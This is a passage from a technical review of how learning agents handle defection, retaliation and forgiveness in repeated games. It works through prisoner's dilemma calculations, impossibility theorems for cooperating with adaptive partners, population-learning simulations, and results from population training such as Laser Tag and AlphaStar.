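The argument leads to definite answers for records that do occur in training. In one example, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Its partner has always cooperated but now defects for the first time while the agent cooperates, with ten rounds remaining. The example assumes that nobody slips again and that neither player tries to profit from a defection in the last round.

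The partner may be a tit-for-tat player that slipped. It may be a grim-trigger player that slipped, in which case it will go on cooperating unless the agent defects. Or it may have switched to defecting forever. The agent considers three responses:

- **Tolerate once.** Cooperate in the next round, and defect for the rest of the game if the partner defects again.
- **Punish once and return.** Defect in the next round. If the partner defects in that round too, keep defecting. If it cooperates, go back to cooperating and overlook one defection in reply, but defect for the rest of the game if the partner defects again after that.
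- **Defect forever.**

The table adds up the agent's rewards over the ten rounds.

| Response | Tit-for-tat, slipped | Grim trigger, slipped | Now defects forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerate once | 10 × 3 = 30 | 10 × 3 = 30 | 0 + 9 × 1 = 9 |
| Punish once and return | 5 + 0 + 8 × 3 = 29 | 5 + 0 + 0 + 7 × 1 = 12 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Defect forever | 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 | 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 | 10 × 1 = 10 |

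An agent loses few points by punishing a tit-for-tat player. It gets 5 points for defecting against a cooperator and 0 when the partner defects in return, and then cooperation resumes. A grim-trigger player never cooperates again after being punished, and the agent wastes two rounds of cooperation finding this out.

Let p be the chance that the partner slipped, and let g be the share of grim-trigger players among partners that slip. Compared with punishing once, tolerating gains 1 point with a tit-for-tat player and 18 with a grim-trigger player, and it loses 1 point if the partner has switched. Tolerating is therefore better when

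p × [(1 − g) × 1 + g × 18] > (1 − p) × 1

which simplifies to p(1 + 17g) > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (2 + 17g).

| Share of grim-trigger players (g) | Tolerating is better if p is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 |

When no partners play grim trigger, tolerance is better only if a slip is more likely than a switch. If grim-trigger players make up a fifth of the partners that slip, tolerance is better even when there is an 80% chance that the partner has switched permanently. Training with these vindictive partners need not make an agent vindictive, because the best response to them here is to avoid provoking them.

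Defecting forever beats punishing once only if more than 15 in 17 partners who slip are grim-trigger players. Even then, tolerating the slip is better than both as long as p is above 1/17, or about 6%.

A longer game favors tolerance only if there are some grim-trigger players. With n rounds left, for n of at least 3, the 17 in the formula becomes 2n − 3, so with such players the threshold falls as n grows. Without them, it stays at one half however many rounds remain.

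The gains can also be small. In the example with 600 episodes, p is five sixths. If g is zero, tolerating earns an average of 26.5 points over the ten rounds and punishing once earns 25.8, so imperfect training could settle on either. If g is 0.2, the difference grows to 3.5 points and is much easier to learn.

The agent learns from the value of p in training, which may differ from the value among the partners it meets later. Suppose slips outnumber switches by 5:1 in a pool, but the training method favors hard partners, as a league does, and gives ten times as much weight to those that switch. The odds of a slip against a switch fall from 5:1 to 1:2, and p falls from 0.83 to 0.33. If the pool has no grim-trigger players, the agent now learns to punish. Ortega and colleagues mention adjusting the task distribution to the agent's performance as a way to train risk-sensitive agents. In a cooperative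 game, this could also make an agent too quick to treat a slip as a switch.

### Partners that defect until someone punishes them

In the example so far, punishment never improves the partner's behavior. Now suppose some partners defect to see what they can get away with. They keep defecting as long as the agent cooperates, but return to cooperating permanently once the agent defects.

With a partner like this, punishing immediately and then returning to cooperation earns 1 + 9 × 3 = 28 points. Tolerating one more defection before punishing earns 0 + 1 + 8 × 3 = 25. Each further round of tolerance lowers the total by another 3 points, because it replaces a round of mutual cooperation with one in which the agent earns nothing. An agent that never punishes earns 0.

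To collect those 28 points, the agent has to offer cooperation again after punishing, even though the partner defected during the punishment. The rules above don't do this, so both "tolerate once" and "punish once" need the extra step. It costs each of them 1 point if the partner has switched for good, which leaves the difference between them unchanged. Let s be the chance of a permanent switch and q the chance that the partner is testing the agent. Tolerating is now better when

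p(1 + 17g) > s + 3q

If half of the partners that didn't slip are testing the agent, the threshold for p rises from 0.50 to 0.67 with no grim-trigger players, and from 0.19 to 0.31 with g at 0.2. Response oracles and exploiters are likely to produce such partners. A pool with many of them rewards a prompt but brief response, since lasting retaliation would lose most of the 28 points.

### Two partners that no strategy can satisfy

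All of this requires the training partners to resemble the ones the agent meets later. An agent that could learn to cooperate with any partner would be better, but Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that no algorithm can guarantee this, even if the partner is always willing to forgive.

Adaptive regret measures how much more an agent would have earned per round, in the long run, by following the best of a given set of simple policies from the start. It accounts for how the partner would have reacted, whereas the more common measure, external regret, assumes that the partner's moves would have stayed the same. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) shows that external regret is badly suited to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two tit-for-tat players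 that always cooperate each have an external regret of 2 points per round at the usual payoffs, because defecting against the same cooperative moves would have earned 5 instead of 3. An agent that keeps its external regret low has to defect almost all the time.

Loftin and Oliehoek begin with a game in which the agent has two actions and its partner has three. The table gives the agent's payoffs.

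| | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y | Partner plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent plays B | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose an agent faces one of two possible partners. One plays X until the agent plays B, and the other plays Y until the agent plays A. Once provoked, either partner plays Z forever. An agent that knew which partner it had could average 2 points per round with either. Without that knowledge, its first move may provoke the partner, leaving it with 1 point per round for the rest of the game. The best it can do is choose its first move by coin toss and keep playing that move, which earns an expected 1.5 points per round with each partner. Its adaptive regret is therefore half a point per round. A better learning algorithm can't reduce this, because the agent can only identify its partner by making a move that may permanently provoke it.

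After a slip in the prisoner's dilemma, tolerating was safe with both tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Here no move is safe with both partners, and both react to behavior less hostile than a defection.

Loftin and Oliehoek accept that partners this harsh may seem unrealistic in a cooperative setting. However, they think an agent might reasonably fall back on a safe but mediocre policy if its partner's early behavior was unexpected.

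### Forgiving partners are not enough

Loftin and Oliehoek distinguish two assumptions that rule out permanent grudges, which differ in how long the partner may take to forgive.

A partner is flexible if the agent can learn how well a simple policy works by trying it for a fixed number of rounds, whatever happened before. Formally, the average reward over a trial of s rounds must come within c/s^r of a long-run value in expectation, with r above 1/4 and the same constants after every history. Tit-for-tat is flexible because if the agent commits to cooperating, the partner cooperates from the second round of the trial at the latest. An algorithm from 2003 guarantees zero adaptive regret in the long run with flexible partners.

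But many ordinary learners are not flexible. A partner that uses fictitious play responds to the overall frequencies of the agent's past moves. If the agent has played A for 1,000 rounds and then tries B, this partner won't switch to Y until the agent has played B more than 1,000 times. In a 500-round trial, B would appear to earn nothing, although it earns 2 points per round in the long run.

The weaker requirement is that the partner be open-ended, meaning that if the agent commits to a simple policy forever, its long-run average payoff doesn't depend on what happened earlier. The partner may take any amount of time to adjust. Fictitious play meets this requirement in fully cooperative games. Grim trigger doesn't, because a single early mistake lowers the agent's long-run average payoff.

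The impossibility theorem uses a matching game with N actions, where N is at least 3. The agent gets 1 point if both players choose the same action and 0 otherwise. For any learning algorithm, there is an open-ended partner with which the agent's adaptive regret is at least

½ × [(N − 2)/N − δ]²

where δ can be as small as you like. With three actions the bound is only about 0.06 points per round, but with ten it is about 0.32, and it approaches 0.5 as N grows.

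The proof constructs a partner to defeat the algorithm. Suppose the algorithm always eventually settles on one action. The partner plays at random until the agent has almost certainly settled. From then on, it rewards one particular action by matching it, and otherwise keeps playing at random. It picks the action the agent was least likely to settle on, so the agent usually gets 1/N points per round when it could have got 1.

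If the algorithm never settles, the partner works out how long the agent is likely to stay with its current action and plays at random for that long. The partner would then match the agent for as long as it stayed, but the agent has almost always switched by then. Sticking with any action would have earned the agent 1 point per round. Against algorithms that settle in some games and keep switching in others, the partner uses whichever of the two plans does more damage, which leads to the squared term in the bound.

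No amount of patience is enough for every forgiving partner. However long an agent waits for a partner to forgive it before trying something else, some partner would have forgiven it a little later.

Loftin and Oliehoek also try a more lenient measure that doesn't penalize the agent for early mistakes with permanent consequences. The same bound applies.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and a partner must know an algorithm in detail to defeat it. If the algorithm might never settle, the partner may even need a calculation that no computer can finish. The 2022 paper leaves open whether some computable algorithm could succeed with every computable open-ended partner. The theorem is consistent with the Bayesian argument, since an agent can do very well on average over a distribution of partners and still fail with a rare one. The agent fails because it never finds out what its partner would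 have rewarded. Neither player retaliates, since the matching game has no temptation to defect.

Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that partners have sensible reasons for adapting. A partner might, for example, choose the simplest policy that does best given its beliefs about the agent. A partner that is sure the agent will always play A should then always play X, since a grim trigger would be more complex and do no better. They left the design of algorithms for such partners to future work.

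### Partners whose memory fades

Liu and colleagues instead restrict what the partner can remember. They prove that if the partner remembers the past perfectly, the agent's total regret can grow in proportion to the length of the game. Limiting the partner's memory to the last few rounds isn't enough, because its own recent moves can preserve the effect of an old defection. Grim trigger, for example, needs to remember only one round. It defects if either player defected in the previous round, so a single defection makes it defect forever. The restriction therefore has to make the influence of early events on later behavior fade.

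Their guarantees under fading memory cover a narrow range of partners. In a two-player game, the guarantee for one of their algorithms requires that the probability of any action by the partner vary with the history by a factor of at most 8/7. A partner that cooperates 80% of the time after a cooperative move must then cooperate at least 77% of the time after a defection. Such a partner barely reciprocates, so this guarantee has little to do with retaliation.

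Another of their algorithms allows the partner to react much more strongly, as long as both players base their moves on a limited number of recent rounds and sometimes act at random. A grim-trigger player that occasionally moves at random would qualify, because it will eventually cooperate by accident, and an agent that is also cooperating then can restart cooperation. The partner may also change its policy, as long as the total change grows more slowly than the length of the game.

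But this takes many rounds. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the number of rounds required is proportional to the total amount of change divided by ε⁴, where ε is the acceptable regret per round. If ε is 0.1, that is 10,000 rounds for each complete change of policy, before counting constants and smaller factors. Such a guarantee doesn't help an agent with ten rounds left after a first defection.

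An agent can react faster if it has a list of the policies its partner might follow. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) uses a method called fixed-share, which reweights the policies on the list by how well each predicted the partner's latest move. Its guarantee allows for a set number of policy switches within an episode. But the method scores only predictions of the partner's moves, so it offers no guarantee about how the partner would react to punishment.

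### Learning the habits of a population

In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) study a population whose members already cooperate with one another, rather than arbitrary partners, and ask how much an outsider must observe before it can join in. The game has two players with N actions each and lasts a fixed number of rounds, T. Each player has a private type that determines its payoffs.

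The result assumes that the population's members are consistent and compatible. Consistent means that each member has low external regret with high probability, whatever its partner does. Compatible means that when two members play each other, both nearly always earn at least about as much as they would in some Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. Pareto-optimal here means that no other equilibrium is better for both players.

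The outsider studies recorded episodes between members, which include the members' types, and then plays with one member. Loftin and colleagues judge the outsider by altruistic regret, which compares the partner's earnings with what the partner would get in its worst Pareto-optimal equilibrium. The measure doesn't include the outsider's own earnings.

Neither assumption is enough by itself. If members are consistent but not compatible, they may have settled into outcomes that are poor for everyone, and the outsider won't learn to do better even from unlimited recordings of those outcomes. If they are compatible but not consistent, they may use grim triggers, so a single mistake can permanently end cooperation and the outsider has to imitate a member perfectly.

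A secret handshake shows how much data this can take. Suppose that members announce their types to each other with a sequence of k opening moves. There are N^(2k) possible joint openings. If the outsider has seen M of them, its chance of failing the handshake is

(1 − 1/N^k) × (1 − M/N^(2k))

With two actions and four opening moves, there are 256 joint openings, and an outsider that has seen half of them still fails 47% of the time. With ten opening moves, there are about a million joint openings. The number the outsider has to see therefore grows as N^(2k) for N actions and k opening moves, as the theorem states. The last line of the theorem's proof gives N^(3k), which appears to be an algebra error.

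Even when members are consistent and compatible, a failed handshake can leave the outsider with the worst possible altruistic regret, because it never learns its partner's type. The outsider therefore can't expect to cooperate without prior observations. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) applies the same measure to AI systems that talk with people, and notes that a partner's safe response to a failed introduction may be to disengage permanently. A person who does this after one bad conversation is in effect following a grim trigger strategy, perhaps without any wish to punish.

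The positive result is a strategy that Loftin and colleagues call imitate-then-commit. For the first T̃ rounds, the outsider copies what members did in the recordings. It then uses the play so far to calculate a fixed way of playing under which the partner's best response earns it about as much as before. It plays this way until the end. A consistent partner will find a good response to fixed behavior, so the outsider no longer has to imitate anyone. The strategy requires members to reach a good outcome with each other within T̃ rounds.

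The part of the regret that comes from imperfect imitation is at most

N^(2(T̃ + 1)) × (number of types) × T̃² × log(K) / K

where K is the number of recorded episodes. With two actions, two types and five rounds of imitation, it takes about 36 million episodes to bring this term down to 0.1. That is a lot of data for such a small game, although the formula is an upper bound and fewer might do. Still, the amount depends on the length of the imitation phase and not on the length of the whole game. To imitate a member for all of a 100-round game, the first factor alone would be a number with 61 digits.

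This avoids the impossibility theorem by narrowing the range of partners and giving the agent data about them. In a coordination game, the consistency assumption also excludes the partner that takes ever longer to start coordinating, because the delay would make that partner's own regret too high.

The result guarantees very little in the prisoner's dilemma. The only equilibrium of the one-round game is mutual defection, so a population of constant defectors satisfies both assumptions. Two tit-for-tat players that always cooperate fail the consistency assumption because their external regret is 2 points per round. An outsider could therefore meet the altruistic standard by leaving its partner no worse off than if both had defected throughout. Loftin and colleagues acknowledge that consistency can rule out the best outcomes in this game. Their guarantee is useful when players mainly need to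 agree on what to do, but much less useful when cooperation depends on the threat of retaliation.

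## Simulated populations of simple strategies

Best-response theory takes the mix of partners as given. In a simulated population the mix changes too, because every player is also a partner for the others. The players usually follow rules so simple that you can see from the rules how readily they retaliate and forgive.

### How generosity can replace tit-for-tat

In 1992, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations*, the best-known simulation of this kind. They started with 100 strategies, each with randomly chosen levels of reciprocity and forgiveness. In every generation, all the strategies played one another, and each strategy's share of the next generation was proportional to the points it had earned. No player learned, so the population changed only because successful strategies became more common and the others died out.

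Simulated populations of simple strategies usually end in constant defection, as Wolfe and Plotkin note in their account of this work. Occasionally, tit-for-tat becomes established and allows the spread of generous tit-for-tat, which defectors can't invade. Sigmund told Discover magazine that he did not want to give the impression that generous cooperation was the usual outcome.

Average payoffs explain why the order matters. The table below uses the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and assumes long games in which both players very rarely make mistakes. Generous tit-for-tat forgives a defection with probability one third.

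| Points per round for | Against always-defect | Against tit-for-tat | Against generous tit-for-tat | Against always-cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 2.33 | 5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 2.25 | 3 | 3 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 0.67 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In a population of defectors and tit-for-tat players, a generous newcomer scores a third of a point less per round than tit-for-tat does against a defector, but 0.75 more against a tit-for-tat player. It scores higher overall once defectors make up less than about 69% of the population. Without accidental slips, two tit-for-tat players would score 3 each per round, and generosity would gain nothing. Forgiveness therefore helps here only because players slip, and only after stricter players have reduced the number of defectors.

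Generous players can't easily keep out unconditional cooperators, who earn the same 3 points. If those cooperators drift above a quarter of the population, a defector outscores the generous players and cooperation can collapse. Lorens Imhof and Nowak later added mutation, which keeps introducing new strategies, and found that the population cycled between cooperation and defection indefinitely.

But more variety can also help cooperation. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) reports that intermediate mutation rates helped cooperation in conditions where it would otherwise rarely emerge. The resulting mix of strategies destabilized constant defection but left the cooperative equilibria stable.

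### Generosity, contrition and Pavlov

A generous player overlooks some of its partner's defections. A contrite player that defects by mistake accepts its partner's retaliation and keeps cooperating, but it still retaliates against unprovoked defections until the partner cooperates.

Wu and Axelrod compared these two remedies for noise with Pavlov, using tournaments, theoretical analysis and simulations of changing populations. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. When the other players had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat restored cooperation even more quickly. Wu and Axelrod did not find Pavlov robust.

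Working through a single slip in round 3 suggests why the other players matter so much.

| Who slips | Partner's strategy | Contrite agent, rounds 1–8 | Partner, rounds 1–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Tit-for-tat | C C D C C C C C | C C C D C C C C |
| Partner | Tit-for-tat | C C C D C D C D | C C D C D C D C |
| Partner | Contrite tit-for-tat | C C C D C C C C | C C D C C C C C |

A contrite agent can repair its own slips with either partner. But when a plain tit-for-tat partner slips, the agent retaliates, the partner retaliates for that, and the agent regards the second defection as unprovoked. The two then keep alternating defections, as a pair of tit-for-tat players would. A generous agent would eventually break the cycle, whoever slipped. A constant defector gains nothing from contrition, since the agent makes amends only for its own mistakes, but the agent has to know when it has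 made one.

These remedies lead to different responses when a partner suddenly defects. A contrite agent always retaliates at the first unprovoked defection, however long the two have cooperated, but never for longer than the partner defects. A generous agent sometimes lets the defection pass. If the partners have learned to deal with noise but the agent has not, its immediate retaliation does little harm, because they will accept it.

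Pavlov did better in a different population. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993), a follow-up to their earlier simulation, reports that it was unexpectedly successful in varied populations with mutation and selection. Part of its advantage is that it stops unconditional cooperators from spreading, which would make it easier for defectors to invade. If a Pavlov player defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator, it gets 5 points and keeps defecting. But the partner never defected, and Pavlov doesn't cooperate with it again until another accident occurs, so the behavior that protects the population would look like exploitation from the partner's side.

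### Winning a tournament with many kinds of opponents

In a tournament, the entrants take the place of the evolving population. The code for the entries to Axelrod's second tournament, which tit-for-tat won, survives. Axelrod (1993), in *Read Me (TourExec Documentation)*, describes a program that runs all 63 entries with an adjustable amount of noise. Later researchers revived the original code to repeat the tournament. According to *A new preprint* (2025), they could not reproduce the results exactly because one strategy did unexpectedly badly, but tit-for-tat again performed best.

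Reproducing the result with the same entrants doesn't show that it would hold with others. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer*, reanalyzed data from the first tournament along with more recent data. They concluded that tit-for-tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the criterion for winning and the payoffs.

In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Harper, Knight and colleagues used a computer to search for winning strategies against a library of more than 170 opponents, instead of relying on people to submit them. They largely used evolutionary search, which scores a set of candidate strategies, keeps the best, alters them at random and scores them again. The trained strategies won standard tournaments against the whole library. They were also among the top performers when moves sometimes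 went wrong, along with Au and Nau's hand-designed noise filter.

This is a small-scale version of population training, and the variety clearly helped. But the strategies competed against the same library they had trained on, so their wins are weak evidence of how they would do with new partners. Also, no opponent switched programs during a match. Au and Nau's program did as well as the trained strategies under noise because it was designed to distinguish stray moves from lasting changes, whereas the trained strategies had to find some equivalent by trial and error.

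*Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) compares 195 strategies across thousands of tournaments to find what the winners have in common. No strategy did well in every setting. Much as Axelrod had advised, the best performers tended to avoid defecting first, answer defection and be generous. But they were also a little envious, more sophisticated than tit-for-tat, and adapted to their environment. In particular, strategies did best when they cooperated as often as the tournament's population did overall. The right amount of tolerance therefore depends partly on the other entrants, and a strategy tuned to one tournament may be too soft or too harsh for the next.

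### When a selfish learner gains by cooperating

The players in these simulations copy successful strategies or keep the ones they entered with, whereas agents in reinforcement learning adjust their own behavior. Wolfe and Plotkin study a simple version of this in their October 2026 paper. Each learner has a level of reciprocity and a level of forgiveness. After playing everybody, it changes both slightly in the direction that would raise its own average payoff fastest. This procedure is called gradient ascent, and the learning rate sets how large each change is.

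A player who cooperates loses c points and gives the co-player b points. In the main simulations, c is 0.5 and b is 1, so two cooperators each get 0.5 points per round and two defectors get 0. Wolfe and Plotkin define a player's degree of reciprocity, r, as its reciprocity minus its forgiveness. This is how much more likely the player is to cooperate after a cooperative move than after a defection.

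If a learner raises its long-run rate of cooperation by some amount, its co-player's rate rises by r times that amount. The learner's payoff therefore changes by

(b × r − c) × (increase in the learner's own rate of cooperation)

A learner gains by cooperating more if the co-player's degree of reciprocity is above c/b, which is one half here, and by cooperating less if it is below. The next table shows what a learner gains by cooperating in an extra 10% of rounds.

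| Co-player | Degree of reciprocity | Change in learner's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | +0.05 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiveness one third | 2/3 | +0.017 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiveness one half | 1/2 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | −0.05 |
| Always defect | 0 | −0.05 |

The last two rows are the same, so an unconditional cooperator teaches a selfish learner to defect as strongly as a constant defector does. Neither partner responds to what the learner does, so the learner gains nothing by cooperating. A pool of very forgiving training partners would not make such a learner forgiving.

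### The collapse of forgiveness

Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners with random starting probabilities. Only one in eight random strategies has a degree of reciprocity above one half, so most co-players reward defection. They calculate that, against this initial mix, every strategy gains by lowering both its reciprocity and its forgiveness.

In one population, all the learners had a learning rate of 0.2. In the other, the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average. In both, every learner's forgiveness fell to the minimum of 0.001. The population with equal rates then ended in constant defection, while the one with varied rates recovered and approached generous tit-for-tat.

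Reciprocity survives because some players learn slowly. At first, reciprocity and forgiveness fall together in every player, but they hardly change in the slow learners, while the fast learners become defectors. A player uses its reciprocity only after its co-player cooperates, and its forgiveness only after its co-player defects. Once nearly everyone defects, a co-player cooperates in about one round in 1,000, so forgiveness is used in the other 999 and falls 999 times as fast as reciprocity. A slow learner that still has high reciprocity at that point loses its forgiveness but keeps nearly all of its reciprocity, so it ends up close to tit-for-tat.

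With equal rates, no player stays reciprocal enough. At the low point, average reciprocity is higher than in the population with varied rates, but the maximum is lower. A population of moderately reciprocal players rewards defection, while one with many defectors and some strong reciprocators can recover. Wolfe and Plotkin prove a sufficient condition for this recovery, assuming that forgiveness stays at its minimum. For a mixture of only tit-for-tat players and constant defectors, the condition is a tit-for-tat share of about one third. The condition isn't necessary, and their simulated population began to recover before meeting it.

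They also changed the learning rates at the low point to test when the variation matters. A population that had reached that point with varied rates still recovered after they gave every agent the same, sufficiently low rate, while one that had reached it with equal rates still ended in defection after they introduced variation. In both cases, the spread of reciprocity at the low point had already determined the outcome.

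The recovery starts late and then happens quickly. Learners with varied rates were still at minimum forgiveness at step 4,500. By step 5,800, all of them had the maximum reciprocity of 0.999, and their average forgiveness was 0.41. If training had stopped at step 4,500, it would have seemed to teach players never to forgive.

Forgiveness then moves towards 1 − c/b, or one half. As the average nears this level, a few very forgiving learners start to cooperate less, because their co-players seldom punish them. The rest become slightly less forgiving in response, which reduces the gain from exploitation. One learner's reciprocity was still only 0.68 after 25,000 steps, but a much longer simulation of a reduced population suggests that it would eventually recover.

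The result also depends on the game and the number of players. Across simulated populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, cooperation was more common when the benefit was larger relative to the cost. At some intermediate benefit-to-cost ratios, only populations with highly varied learning rates cooperated. Outcomes were mixed in populations of 10 but almost predictable in populations of 1,000. This is a reason to be cautious about small training populations, such as the 30 agents in Capture the Flag.

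### Shocks to a cooperative population

A slight increase in forgiveness can destabilize a population of generous tit-for-tat players. At a forgiveness of exactly 1 − c/b, every player's degree of reciprocity equals c/b, so nobody gains by changing. If all of them become slightly more forgiving, their degree of reciprocity falls below c/b and everyone gains by cooperating less. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that a population with equal learning rates can't return to generous tit-for-tat after such a shift, provided the common rate is not too high. In their simulation, forgiveness fell to its minimum after everyone's forgiveness was raised by just one millionth.

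They then tested less uniform shocks in populations of 250 learners. Each population started at generous tit-for-tat. They then picked a random share of its members, from about 1% to all of them, and moved each one's strategy by up to 0.01 in a random direction. They ran 500 simulations with equal learning rates and 500 with varied rates. Every learner in every population returned to maximum reciprocity when the rates varied, and none did when they were equal.

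Random learning errors may also help a population recover cooperation, as varied rates do. When Wolfe and Plotkin added small random changes to each update in a population with equal rates, the players again ended up near generous tit-for-tat, though with somewhat more spread between them. The same kind of noise did not prevent cooperation from collapsing in isolated pairs. Of 1,000 pairs, 98.9% had fallen below 5% cooperation by step 1,240. In these simulations, selfish learners therefore needed both a population and something that kept its members from all changing strategy in the same way at once.

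This noise affects what the players learn. It is separate from the occasional slips in their moves, which the model already includes and which did not prevent the collapse.

### Selfish learning in pairs and in crowds

Two earlier papers support the contrast between pairs and populations. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) simulated 100,000 pairs of selfish learners. Each learner tried small random changes to its strategy and kept those that raised its own payoff. Only about 6% of pairs ended in mutual cooperation, although the benefit of cooperating was twice its cost, the same ratio as in Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations.

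Changing one learner's objective was also enough to overcome mutual defection, without a varied population. The modified learner tried to raise the pair's combined payoff when the two were doing about equally well, and to reduce the gap between them otherwise. It cooperated conditionally, which gave selfish partners a selfish reason to cooperate too. Most of them did, even when both players began as constant defectors.

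McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, kept the learners selfish but changed how they were paired. They simulated 1,000 learners with the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs. In fixed pairs, the average payoff settled slightly above 1 point per round, close to the payoff for mutual defection. When each learner got a random new partner before every update, the average fell at first and then rose to 3, the payoff for full cooperation. In a simpler version of the model, the players ended up reliably cooperating after a partner cooperated and forgiving a limited share of defections, as in Wolfe and Plotkin's population.

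In a fixed pair, two unconditional cooperators who learn from each other soon discover that they lose nothing by defecting, and they end in mutual defection. Two tit-for-tat players start out cooperating at the same rate, but they keep cooperating. In a population, a few strong reciprocators can influence many partners, including those who have already turned to defection.

Wolfe and Plotkin's equal-rate population seems to contradict this, because the learners with random partners also had equal learning rates and yet cooperated. Random meetings make each learner's updates uneven, somewhat like the added noise, but this may not fully explain the difference. Both papers also model infinite populations, in which chance differences between meetings average out, and their results still disagree. The studies use different payoffs and somewhat different update rules, either of which could matter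 as much as the meetings.

Random partners can do worse than fixed ones. In a game where two players want to end up together but each prefers a different place, fixed pairs quickly reached nearly the best average payoff, while learners with changing partners struggled. A fixed pair can settle on whose preference prevails, but that agreement is of little use with a new partner.

### Facing a partner who changes during the game

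In all of these learning models, players change strategies only between repeated games, though a learner's next partner may behave differently from its last one. The shocks in Wolfe and Plotkin's recovery tests also occur between games, and the population recovers because its members learn new strategies over many later steps, without any individual player detecting a change in its partner.

Players that respond only to the last move cannot detect a shift in a partner's strategy. Suppose two players from the final population, each with a forgiveness of one half, are cooperating when one of them switches to constant defection. The other keeps cooperating in half of the rounds for the rest of the game. Its payoff drops from 0.5 per round to −0.25, when it could get 0 by defecting. The player that switched still gets 0.5 per round, so the retaliation gives it no reason to return to cooperation.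 A tit-for-tat player would lose half a point once and nothing more.

The forgiveness that emerges in these populations is the same for every defection. It handles slips well, but the best response to a possible slip would become less forgiving as evidence of a real switch accumulated. An agent with a longer memory could forgive the first defection and stop forgiving after the third. Wolfe and Plotkin left longer memories to future work. They note that even remembering one's own last move would allow new strategies, such as extortionate ones, that might alter the low point on which their result depends.

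Their learners can also calculate exactly how a small change in strategy would affect their average payoff against the entire population, whereas a reinforcement learning agent has to estimate this from a limited number of noisy episodes. Wolfe and Plotkin say that the effect of sampling only some opponents is unknown. Exact calculation may not be essential, since McAvoy and colleagues found that learners with random partners also did very well when they tried nearby strategies and kept the better ones. But they still compared the strategies' true average payoffs, which aren't affected by luck in individual games.

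## Evidence from competitive games

Much of the evidence on training with varied opponents comes from games with a winner and a loser. These games can show whether such training prepares an agent for unfamiliar play, but not whether the agent has become tolerant, because the players have no cooperation to withdraw.

### Pairing agents with strangers

One way to find out how closely an agent has fitted its co-player is to swap the co-player after training. Lanctot and colleagues did this with pairs of independent learners. They trained several pairs in the same way, changing only the random seed, and then matched agents from different pairs. They call the effect joint policy correlation and measure it as the share of reward lost:

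loss = (D − O) / D

D is the average combined reward of two agents that trained together, and O is the average for two that trained separately. Since all the agents had the same kind of training, a drop from D to O means they had learned habits that worked only with their own co-player.

The main test was Laser Tag, in which two players move around a grid they can only partly see and fire light beams at each other. A player who hits the other twice gets 1 point and sends the other back to a starting position. The player who was hit loses no points, so this version isn't strictly zero-sum. If it were, the combined reward would always be zero and the formula would be useless.

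Lanctot and colleagues compared the independent learners with agents trained by a parallel approximation of PSRO. This method trains ten levels of policies at once, each against a mixture of policies from its own and lower levels. The maps are ordered from smallest to largest.

| Map | Independent learners: together / strangers | Loss | PSRO approximation: together / strangers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
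| small2 | 30.44 / 20.03 | 34% | 28.20 / 26.63 | 6% |
| small3 | 23.06 / 9.06 | 61% | 27.00 / 23.45 | 13% |
| small4 | 20.15 / 5.71 | 72% | 18.72 / 15.90 | 15% |

The losses here follow from the formula. For small3, the paper prints 62.5% and 8.2%, which don't match its own average rewards.

On the largest map, training against a mixture reduced the loss by 57 percentage points. Most of that reduction came from the first few levels. With three levels the loss was down to 25%, and going from five levels to ten lowered it only from 15.6% to 15.0%. Because the loss is based on total tags, it shows that strangers scored fewer tags between them, but not which of them would win.

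Agents with broader training did worse in two other games, one about gathering apples and one about finding a path. The independent learners lost at most about 2% with strangers in these games, presumably because the players didn't need to coordinate, so the PSRO agents had little to gain. The PSRO agents earned 5% less than the independent learners in the apple game and 17% less in the path game, even with the co-players they had trained with.

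In Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards, agents trained by a neural-network version of fictitious self-play were harder to exploit than the PSRO agents, but the PSRO agents, which had trained against the mixture, won more against a fixed set of programs. Lanctot and colleagues think the PSRO agents had learned to recognize flaws in a weaker opponent's play and exploit them during the episode.

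### What exploiters and old opponents added to AlphaStar

AlphaStar's league had far more opponents, and Vinyals and colleagues trained agents without some of its parts to test what those parts contributed. To save computation, they ran these tests on one map with one of StarCraft's three races and limited training to 10 billion steps.

| League | Elo rating of main agents | Relative population performance |
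|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| Main agents and both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

Relative population performance is one league's expected share of wins against another when each league's players are mixed in the way that is hardest to exploit. Training with exploiters improved both this measure and the agents' rating. The 284-point gain in rating corresponds to winning roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of games against the agents trained without exploiters.

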